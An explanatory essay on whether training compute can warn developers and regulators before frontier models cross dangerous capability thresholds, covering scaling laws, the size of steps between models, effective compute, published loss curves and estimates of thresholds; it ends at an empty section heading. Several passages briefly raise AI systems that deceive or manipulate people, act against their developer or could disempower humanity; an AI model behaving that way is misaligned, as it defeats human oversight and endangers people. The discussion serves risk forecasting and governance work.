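# Can training compute give fine-grained warning of dangerous AI capabilities? Step size between frontier models and uncertainty about the threshold

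## What does it mean for training compute to give warning?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the largest language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and some of the capabilities that more compute may bring are dangerous. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities, including breaking into computer systems and giving usable instructions for a biological weapon.

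A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator judges that a model needs new safeguards. Both would like warning before a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability any developer has reached) crosses such a threshold. Training compute is an obvious thing to watch because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it begins. Its usefulness as a warning depends on how much compute increases from one model to the next and how precisely anyone can locate the threshold.

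### Counting the operations

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP measures a total, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures the speed of a chip. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one NVIDIA A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in a week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, put the largest training runs at probably more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A single A100 at full speed would take about ten thousand years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

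Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two common ways to calculate total training compute. The first, based on the model's design, multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of training examples, the number of passes through the data, and six. The factor of six is the number of operations per parameter for each example: two to run the example forward through the model, and four to work backwards and correct the parameters. The second, based on the hardware, multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip, and the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice, which is typically 30 to 50% in large runs.

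A developer has all these figures for its own run, but outsiders often have to estimate them. Epoch AI rates its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, and gives GPT-4 as an example of the least certain group because that estimate relies on secondhand reporting. A government that relies on public information may therefore be unsure even of how much compute was used to train the last model.

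Heim and Koessler argue that compute is still the best first filter available to regulators. It is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it in advance, and cloud providers can check it without seeing the model's design. Developers also cannot easily cheat, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Lawmakers have found these properties attractive. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order required reporting for models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP until President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

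### From compute to capability

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Researchers measure its loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Post-training follows, and now usually includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good outputs, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a program that runs.

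The case for watching compute rests mostly on pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size increase. Such regularities go by the name of scaling laws. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *L* is the loss and *C* the compute. *L*<sub>∞</sub> is a floor that the loss approaches but never goes below, and *A* and *α* are positive constants that researchers fit to measurements. The pattern has held over many orders of magnitude in both language and vision. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes a continuing effort to explain it, including the popular suggestion that the data already contain power laws. However, different experimental settings give different slopes, so the formula summarizes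 observations in a given range and may not hold beyond it.

Charts of compute almost always use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude. Half that distance is a factor of about 3.2, since 3.2 times 3.2 is roughly 10. One reason to use a logarithmic axis is the range of the numbers. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) puts GPT-2 at 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and on an ordinary axis long enough for GPT-4, GPT-2 would be indistinguishable from zero. Another reason is that the scaling law becomes a straight line, with slope −*α*, when the loss minus its floor is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. The absolute amount of compute added affects the loss only through the factor by which it increases the total.

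Loss falls slowly as training compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, which means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Forethought points out that halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Developers who want a visibly better model from scale alone therefore have a reason to increase compute in large steps.

Predicting a model's loss is not enough to predict how dangerous it will be. Heim and Koessler describe compute as correlated with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, whereas a dangerous capability is usually a particular skill that a test scores as present or absent. If a task has ten independent steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole task in about one of nine attempts.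 At 95% per step, it succeeds in about three of five. Modest, steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden jump on a test of the whole task. Some jumps also come from changes in how people use a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance rose sharply once users prompted models to work step by step.

RL complicates the matter further because it follows a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes success rates that rise along an S-curve towards a ceiling. The ceiling depends on the training method, and some methods that lead at small compute budgets fall behind at large ones. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, RL took only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, so an observer tracking total compute could nearly ignore it, but that share may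 not stay small. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles, rewarding only completely correct solutions. As the compute budget grew, the optimal share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for a model of 20 million parameters.

In the same experiment, pretraining loss predicted quite well how the models would score after RL, and a smaller test on mathematics showed a similar pattern. On hard puzzles, though, RL sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent before it, so testing for those moves beforehand would have found almost nothing. The result shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in frontier models, since chess puzzles are very different from weapons design and the largest model had a billion parameters.

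Caputo objects more broadly that if developers gain more from letting models reason at length in use, and less from larger pretraining runs, then a count of training operations captures less and less of what makes a model capable.

### Why people want to study systems just below the threshold

With most technologies, a late warning is harmful but tolerable, because engineers can repair what breaks. Warning matters much more when a failure is permanent. A fairly ordinary example is a model whose developer has published its weights (its trained parameters) for download, because nobody can recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous.

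The extreme case is an AI system that could disempower humanity if it tried. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith examines the common saying that people must get such a system right on the first critical try. He observes that people sometimes succeed at complicated things the first time, such as the moon landing, generally by practising in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough to teach them what they need. He also notes that the critical try may happen without anyone knowing it.

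Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, is much more pessimistic about practice. One of the essay's examples is the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, which no test on the ground would have reproduced faithfully. Yudkowsky argues that all the lessons for superhuman AI must come from experiments that humanity survives, and so from weaker systems under different conditions, so the lessons may not carry over.

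Nobody has measured how far findings from weaker systems apply to dangerous ones, but on almost any view a system far below the threshold is a poor one to study. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the lab mice problem, because researchers can't study deception or manipulation in a system too weak to deceive or manipulate people, much as mice can stand in for human patients only up to a point. A system just short of the threshold would be the most informative, since it would show the early form of the behaviour but still be too weak to do irreparable harm. Whether such a system ever exists depends on the size of the steps between frontier models.

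### A step as large as the uncertainty

Suppose a developer's last model used 1 unit of compute, its next will use 10, and the best available evidence puts the threshold for some dangerous capability between 2 and 20 units. The next model will cross the threshold if it is at 5 units but not if it is at 15, and the developer can't tell from compute alone which is true. The developer could calculate a probability of crossing by assuming how likely each part of the range is, but the result would depend on that assumption.

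In the example, the developer can't tell from compute whether the 10-unit model will cross the threshold, because the step and the uncertainty are both factors of ten and the step ends inside the uncertain range. Compute would be enough if the range lay elsewhere. If the threshold were between 200 and 2,000 units, a 10-unit model would be well below it. If it were between 2 and 4 units, the developer should expect to cross it.

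The developer also has no model at 3 or 6 units to examine. It has only the 1-unit model, and the threshold may be at twice that model's compute or at twenty times. The model's behaviour may be a fair guide to what is coming if the threshold is at twice its compute, but a poor one if it is at twenty times. The developer cannot tell from compute which is the case.

### Forecast, alarm and finding

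People use the word "warning" for three different things here, which differ in when they come and in what they leave time to do.

A forecast is made before the training run. Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers study weaker models, from earlier runs and from small experiments leading up to the new one, and try to predict the results of the planned run. If the prediction is worrying, the developer can avoid creating a dangerous model by delaying the run, changing the training data or methods, or training a smaller model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) expresses the hope that scaling laws could predict dangerous capabilities themselves from compute, data and algorithm. Forecasts rely on compute more than other kinds of warning do, because there is not yet a model to test.

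An alarm is a warning that comes during the training run. Researchers test the partly trained model at regular intervals of compute, and a bad result gives the developer grounds to pause. The evidence of danger comes from the tests, and compute only determines when to run them. By the time of a bad result, the developer may already have a saved copy of the model with some of the worrying ability, which it would have to guard against theft.

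A finding before release comes from tests on the finished model, so it can be the most direct evidence of the three. The developer can still withhold the model or restrict access to it. But it has already built the model it was worried about and may be using it internally, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders see little. A finding at this stage may be soon enough for a risk that begins with public misuse, but it may be too late for a risk of theft or of a model that acts against its developer.

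A useful warning, in any of these forms, arrives early enough to act on and is specific enough to justify acting. These requirements conflict because earlier warnings tend to be less specific. A prediction that some future model will probably be able to help build a weapon is early, but it gives no developer a reason to stop this month's training run. Proof that a released model has already given such help is specific enough, but it comes after the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem for governments, the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks ineffective or harmful rules and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

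A warning must be more specific when acting on it would be more disruptive. The computing for a frontier run cost about $500 million by the same assessment, so a developer will want strong evidence before abandoning one. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers limit the losses from a halt in advance by keeping other useful work ready for the idle chips and avoiding firm promises about release dates. Less disruptive measures need less evidence. Heim and Koessler would let a compute figure trigger notification, closer testing and some precautions that the developer may drop if they prove unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. By that standard, the developer about to move from 1 unit to 10 has enough reason to tighten security and schedule more tests, but would need more evidence about the threshold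 to justify cancelling the run.

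## How large are the steps between frontier models?

At the current pace, which Epoch AI measures as fivefold growth a year, the jump from 1 unit of compute to 10 in the example above takes about seventeen months. The step between two models *t* years apart is a factor of 5<sup>*t*</sup>, which is 1.5 after three months, 2.2 after six months, 5 after a year and 25 after two years. Developers on the same trend can therefore take very different steps, depending on whether they train a new model every quarter or every two years.

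The compute used to train the leading models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Developers have used more chips in parallel, better chips and longer training runs, and the cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch expects compute to keep growing at the same pace through 2030, but its chip supply figures give some reason for doubt. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the compute used in the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold a year, those runs must use a larger share of the world's chips each year or last longer, and neither can continue indefinitely.

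### From one named generation to the next

The steps between the early GPT models were much larger than the yearly trend suggests, because OpenAI released the models years apart. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Multiplying these numbers together and then by six, as in the first counting method described earlier, gives about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The table combines this estimate with Forethought's figures for GPT-2 and GPT-4 and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s lower bound for the largest runs.

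| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Factor over the row above | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | – | Outside estimate |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | about 80 | Published size and data |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | about 65 | Secondhand reports |
| Largest runs by early 2026 | – | above 10<sup>26</sup> | above 5 | Probable lower bound |

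Each full generation used nearly two orders of magnitude more training compute than the last. The GPT-4 estimate is uncertain, however. Taken literally, Epoch's margin of a factor of 31 means that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 could be anywhere from a factor of 2 to a factor of 2,000. The best estimate is a factor of 65 over a little less than three years, or about 4.4 times a year, which fits the general trend.

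After GPT-4, OpenAI's version numbers stopped tracking training compute. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less of it than GPT-4.5, released that February. At the time, post-training was giving OpenAI more improvement per operation than a larger pretraining run would have. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees the same pattern in figures OpenAI has since published on how well its models predict text. GPT-5.2 was hardly better at this than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier, and GPT-4.5 was about level with the much later GPT-5.5. The next large improvement in pretraining began with GPT-5.3, in the middle of a numbered series, so an outsider who expected large steps only at round version numbers would have missed it.

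### Releases every few weeks

Developers now release models so often that the step from one to the next looks small. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale, and Epoch AI lists the models that set a new record on it. These are the records from the end of March 2025 to early March 2026.

| Model | Date | ECI | Rise in points | Days since the last record |
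|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | – | – |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 56 |
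| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 28 |

On average, a new record came every six weeks and added 1.7 points. At the trend rate, compute grows by a factor of only 1.2 in six weeks. This might reassure anyone worried about a tenfold jump, since there seems to be an intermediate system to study every month or two.

The index is barely precise enough to measure steps this small. The narrowest confidence interval in the list, for o3, runs from 145.3 to 148.5, which is wider than the largest rise in the table. Neighbouring models may still be in the right order, because benchmark errors tend to affect both, but the size of any single step is quite uncertain.

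The table also combines two developers' models, two from Google and seven from OpenAI. A developer can examine its own models far more closely than a competitor's, and the steps between its own models are larger than those in the combined table. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 4.8 points above OpenAI's previous best, GPT-5 Pro, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro came between them and accounted for more than half of that increase.

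A more serious problem is that several releases can come from one pretraining run. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a graph of Anthropic's models on a variant of the index, including some that Anthropic had not released. In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public ones, and took each pair to be different versions of one pretrained model. The scores within a pair differed by 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at that graph's trend of 29 points a year. The matching dates are only circumstantial evidence, but developers commonly refine one pretrained model several times.

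Post-training releases give testers more systems to examine, but these all use nearly the same pretraining compute, and the next pretraining run may still be several times larger. A company could release four models from one run, each slightly better than the one before, and then a fifth from a run with ten times the compute. Testing the first four would show how much post-training can improve the old model, but not what the extra pretraining does.

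### Effective compute

Counting operations also misses improvements in how efficiently developers use them. If a new method reaches the same result as an old one with a third of the operations, a run using the new method is equivalent to one three times larger using the old method. Effective compute is the amount of training compute that older methods would have needed to reach the same result. The step in effective compute between two models is the step in raw compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

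Patel and Han (2026) measured how much published methods improved between 2019 and 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year, they chose a representative open recipe for building and training a model and a representative public collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

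The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of roughly 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in raw compute, this would make effective compute grow a little more than ninefold a year. On this estimate, a developer would reach a tenfold step in about a year, compared with seventeen months from raw compute alone.

The estimate may be wrong in either direction for frontier models, because 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP is ten million times less than the largest runs use. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which can absorb poor text along with good. They also think better recipes have helped mainly by preventing failures that appear only at scale, which makes very large runs possible. An experiment with small models can't measure that benefit. Their figures cover only pretraining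 with public methods, and the leading developers keep most of their methods private.

Effective compute is closer to what a safety team needs to know than raw compute is. Similarly, a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz says that greater efficiency seems to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. But nobody can measure effective compute directly. Estimating it requires choosing an old method as the baseline and a test on which to compare it with the new one, and different choices give different estimates.

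### The published loss curves

Pretraining loss avoids part of this difficulty because it reflects both how much compute a developer used and how well they used it. Developers rarely publish their loss figures, but OpenAI's chief scientist did so on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the industry should use pretraining loss to compare models and as a basis for shared safety standards.

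OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in a text (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and 0.76 means about 47%.

OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

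In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The ratio depends on the method of fitting, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

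Reducing loss from 0.76 to the range that OpenAI expects to be transformative would have taken about three years at the old rate, but would take five or six months at the new one. The lower end of that range is 0.08 below 0.76, the same as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

One explanation of the break is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, points out that OpenAI had by most accounts failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than its last successful pretraining run had used. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated research, and then scaled up quickly with chips it already had. gw treats this as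 the default explanation, which any alternative must improve on, but doesn't claim to have proved it. It is consistent with the forecast in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that training compute would increase substantially in 2026, probably mostly in pretraining.

A rough calculation also supports the idea of catching up. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, the compute needed for a given loss varies as the loss to the power of −20. Reducing the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 would then take about 200 times the effective compute. Over the nearly four years between GPT-3.5 and the recent models, that averages a little less than fourfold growth a year, no faster than the industry's trend in raw compute. The acceleration appears because most of the fall came at the end of that period. The factor of 200 is a rough estimate because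 the exponent comes from other text and older models, and an exponent of 0.07 would reduce the factor to about 44.

If gw is right, the episode is a poor guide to future growth, but it shows how a large step can happen. A developer's pretraining stalled while it kept accumulating chips and research, and it then used both within a few months. Averaging over the whole period would hide the jump.

Part of the break may come from how the scores were measured. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, and that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This affects per-token averages, so scores from before and after the change may not be fully comparable unless OpenAI corrected for it. But Mowshowitz doubts that an artifact explains the curve, and a tokenizer change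 in 2024 could not by itself produce a break in 2026.

The chart plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute, which would let outsiders separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, as one would expect if OpenAI had a backlog to clear and Anthropic did not. The two companies used different datasets, so nobody can tell from the curves whose models predict text better.

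### Improvement without a fall in loss

Loss describes a model only at the end of pretraining. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed this limit when he released the company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

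OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show how much a model can improve in that later stage. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that their pretraining losses were roughly the same. Their ECI scores, however, were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from RL. Someone tracking only pretraining loss would have missed this step. At the recent frontier pace of 14 points a year, a 22-point gain would take about nineteen months, but OpenAI released the two models eleven months apart.

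The extra RL would have raised total training compute only slightly while the ratio of RL to pretraining compute was as low as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 3.75%. xAI has since said that it used similar amounts of compute on the two stages for its model Grok 4. A developer that went from DeepSeek's ratio to xAI's with the same pretraining would increase its RL compute about 27-fold, but its total compute would less than double. RL compute can't keep growing like this for long without visibly raising the total, because once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, each further doubling of RL increases the total by at least 50%.

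AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024, but the trend in training compute shows no matching acceleration. The leading explanation is the rise of RL. Epoch AI fits a single trend of fivefold annual growth to training compute since 2020, but the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and developers train them heavily with RL. The timing doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, because a separate Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, some months before those models came out.

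Growth in METR's time horizons, the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, also sped up. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling about every 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025, compared with an earlier estimate of seven months. Epoch finds a smaller acceleration in the same series, about 40%, so the size of the change depends heavily on which models the fit includes and where it places the break in the trend.

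Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures of capability it tested. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no outside tools and five attempts to submit working code. Epoch suggests that recent RL has not focused on tasks with such tight limits. If that is right, a particular dangerous capability may advance by a larger or smaller step than the general index, depending on what the developer chose to train.

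The acceleration may also come at a different time for each developer. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist breaks the ECI down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's showed no change then and roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people attribute the later acceleration to AI systems that help with AI research, but nostalgebraist asks whether it is the same gain from large-scale RL, reaching Anthropic a year later. The data are too sparse to rule out either explanation. If RL speeds up each developer's progress only once, a third company that has not yet had this gain could still move faster than its own record suggests.

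In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress happens without any improvement in loss, using open-weight reasoning models whose base versions anyone can download and test. Among models with the same perplexity, ECI rose over time at 52% of the pace of the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether perplexity was measured on code, web text or other data. So about half of the progress in these models came from something other than better text prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed frontier models, and even less sure that it would hold if developers deliberately limited loss and put their effort elsewhere.

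The reverse also seems to have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching break. Three METR researchers proposed a possible explanation in an informal note on 5 December, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how much they gain from reasoning at greater length (writing more output tokens) before they answer. Both indexes let models use tokens fairly freely, so scores can rise when models get better at using longer reasoning, even if the underlying model predicts text no better. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from longer reasoning before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, which would leave the indexes rising steadily throughout.

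That account is still a hypothesis. If it is correct, the steady rise in ECI hides a change in the kind of system testers examine, from an old pretrained model that reasons for longer to a substantially stronger pretrained model. ECI also averages over general abilities, so a model could improve greatly at one dangerous skill and gain little overall. Its units depend on the statistical model used to compute it, so the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 may not represent the same increase in ability as 22 points higher on the scale.

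The measures also become available at different times. A developer knows the planned compute of a run before it begins. It can measure the loss during pretraining, and can often forecast it from smaller runs. It can calculate an ECI score only once it has a model that can attempt the benchmarks, which is after it has taken the step up from the previous model.

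## How uncertain is the compute level at which a dangerous capability appears?

A developer decides how much compute its next training run will use, but it can only guess how much a dangerous capability needs. The most detailed estimates are for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A specific dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon, may need far less compute, so these estimates are a poor guide to its threshold. They do show how wide the range remained when people tried to calculate a threshold.

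### Estimates based on the brain

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took the human brain as a guide to how much computation general intelligence requires. The main method multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second. *H* is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The last term is the number of horizons needed for training, which grows with the number of parameters *P*. Cotra's central estimates were about 10<sup>16</sup> for *F* and 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> for *P*. The horizon length was the biggest source of uncertainty, since anything from one second to several years seemed plausible.

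Cotra split the horizon into three bands and added three other hypotheses. The table gives her weights, with medians from Epoch AI's summary of the forecast. The medians all assume 2020 algorithms.

| Hypothesis | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 20% |
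| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon up to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | – | 10% |

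The hypotheses' medians span thirteen orders of magnitude. Even the middle half of the weight runs from 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>37</sup>, a factor of ten thousand, without counting the spread within each hypothesis.

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) uses similar figures to study how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. It gives a median requirement of 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms, but also reports results for a median of 10<sup>31</sup>, which is 100,000 times lower.

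In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast that did not depend on the brain. Its "direct approach" estimates how much text a human judge would need to read to reliably tell a model's work from an expert's. If the judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains, the model can write papers that pass for real ones. Scaling laws connect this amount of text to compute because they predict a model's loss from its training compute, and the judge needs more text as the loss approaches its lowest possible value.

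Epoch's 80% interval for the necessary length of text was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, a factor of 111. With the central exponents in Epoch's scaling law, bringing the loss ten times closer to its floor takes about three million times the compute, so this range of text lengths corresponds to a range of about thirteen orders of magnitude in compute. Epoch then narrowed the distribution, partly because the method gives something like an upper bound and partly because runs of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP had not produced transformative AI. The resulting dates for transformative AI still ran from 2025 at the 10th percentile to 2084 at the 90th.

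### Estimates based on what models can do

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) based its estimate on benchmark trends instead of the brain. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could take over all of a leading developer's programming. To estimate the effective compute this would require, the model extrapolates METR's time horizons to a length that the forecasters think would be enough. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to time horizons: the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the company's software engineers.

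The group reports its uncertainty mainly in dates. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the 10th percentile in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90th percentile in 2085. If effective compute kept growing ninefold a year, it would grow about 60,000-fold in the five years between the first two dates. This factor overstates the uncertainty about the threshold, because the dates also reflect uncertainty about how fast compute will grow and algorithms will improve, but the range for the threshold is still wide.

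A smaller model by Thomas Kwa, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), makes it possible to separate the threshold from the dates. The share *f* of AI research work that AI can do follows an S-curve in effective compute *E*:

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + (E_{50}/E)^{v}}$$

*E*<sub>50</sub> is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and *v* sets how steep the curve is. Kwa assumes 1/*v* is between 1.5 and 4.2, so going from 50% to 73% of the work takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. He also assumes AI could do between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026.

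If the share was 50%, AI had already reached the halfway mark. If it was 25%, reaching that mark would take 5 times the current effective compute on the steepest curve and about 100 times on the shallowest. Kwa calls the inputs educated guesses, but the resulting range of one to two orders of magnitude is far narrower than the range of forecasts based on the brain, and the ability in question could itself be dangerous.

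### What counts as crossing the threshold

Real thresholds are less exact than the halfway mark in a formula, and small changes in wording can move them a long way. On Kwa's curve, going from automating half of AI research to automating 99% of it takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute. A developer that sets its threshold at "substantial" automation is therefore looking for a very different system from one that sets it at "nearly complete" automation.

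Coding uplift is a more favourable example. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, while the group's full model gives 32. If the gain (uplift minus one) doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimates, the two figures are three or four months of progress apart. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, that is only about a factor of two in effective compute.

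The uplift from current models is harder to agree on. Kokotajlo estimates it at 2. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4. With the same growth, uplift would reach 20 in about 13 months starting from 4, 21 months from 2, and 44 months from 1.04. The highest and lowest starting points imply thresholds about 300-fold apart in effective compute. This is an extreme comparison, since Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, but even starting points of 2 and 4 imply thresholds fourfold apart.

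Programming is also one of the easier abilities to measure. A company can time its engineers with and without AI, but it can't let amateurs try to build a biological weapon. Tests for biological weapons risk instead use substitutes, such as written questions and harmless laboratory tasks, and experts judge what a given score implies. There is no reason to expect the weapons threshold to fall at the same level of compute as the threshold for automating research.

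Some developers treat a model as having a dangerous capability once they can no longer rule it out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. This lowers the practical threshold to the compute level at which tests can't rule the capability out, even if models don't have it yet. A better test might then raise the threshold without any change in the models.

The EU's AI Act is similarly vague, defining systemic risk by "high-impact capabilities". The Act's FLOP figure creates only a presumption, but Caputo expects it to matter more in practice than that suggests, because it is the only definite cutoff the definition gives regulators.

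### Improvement after training

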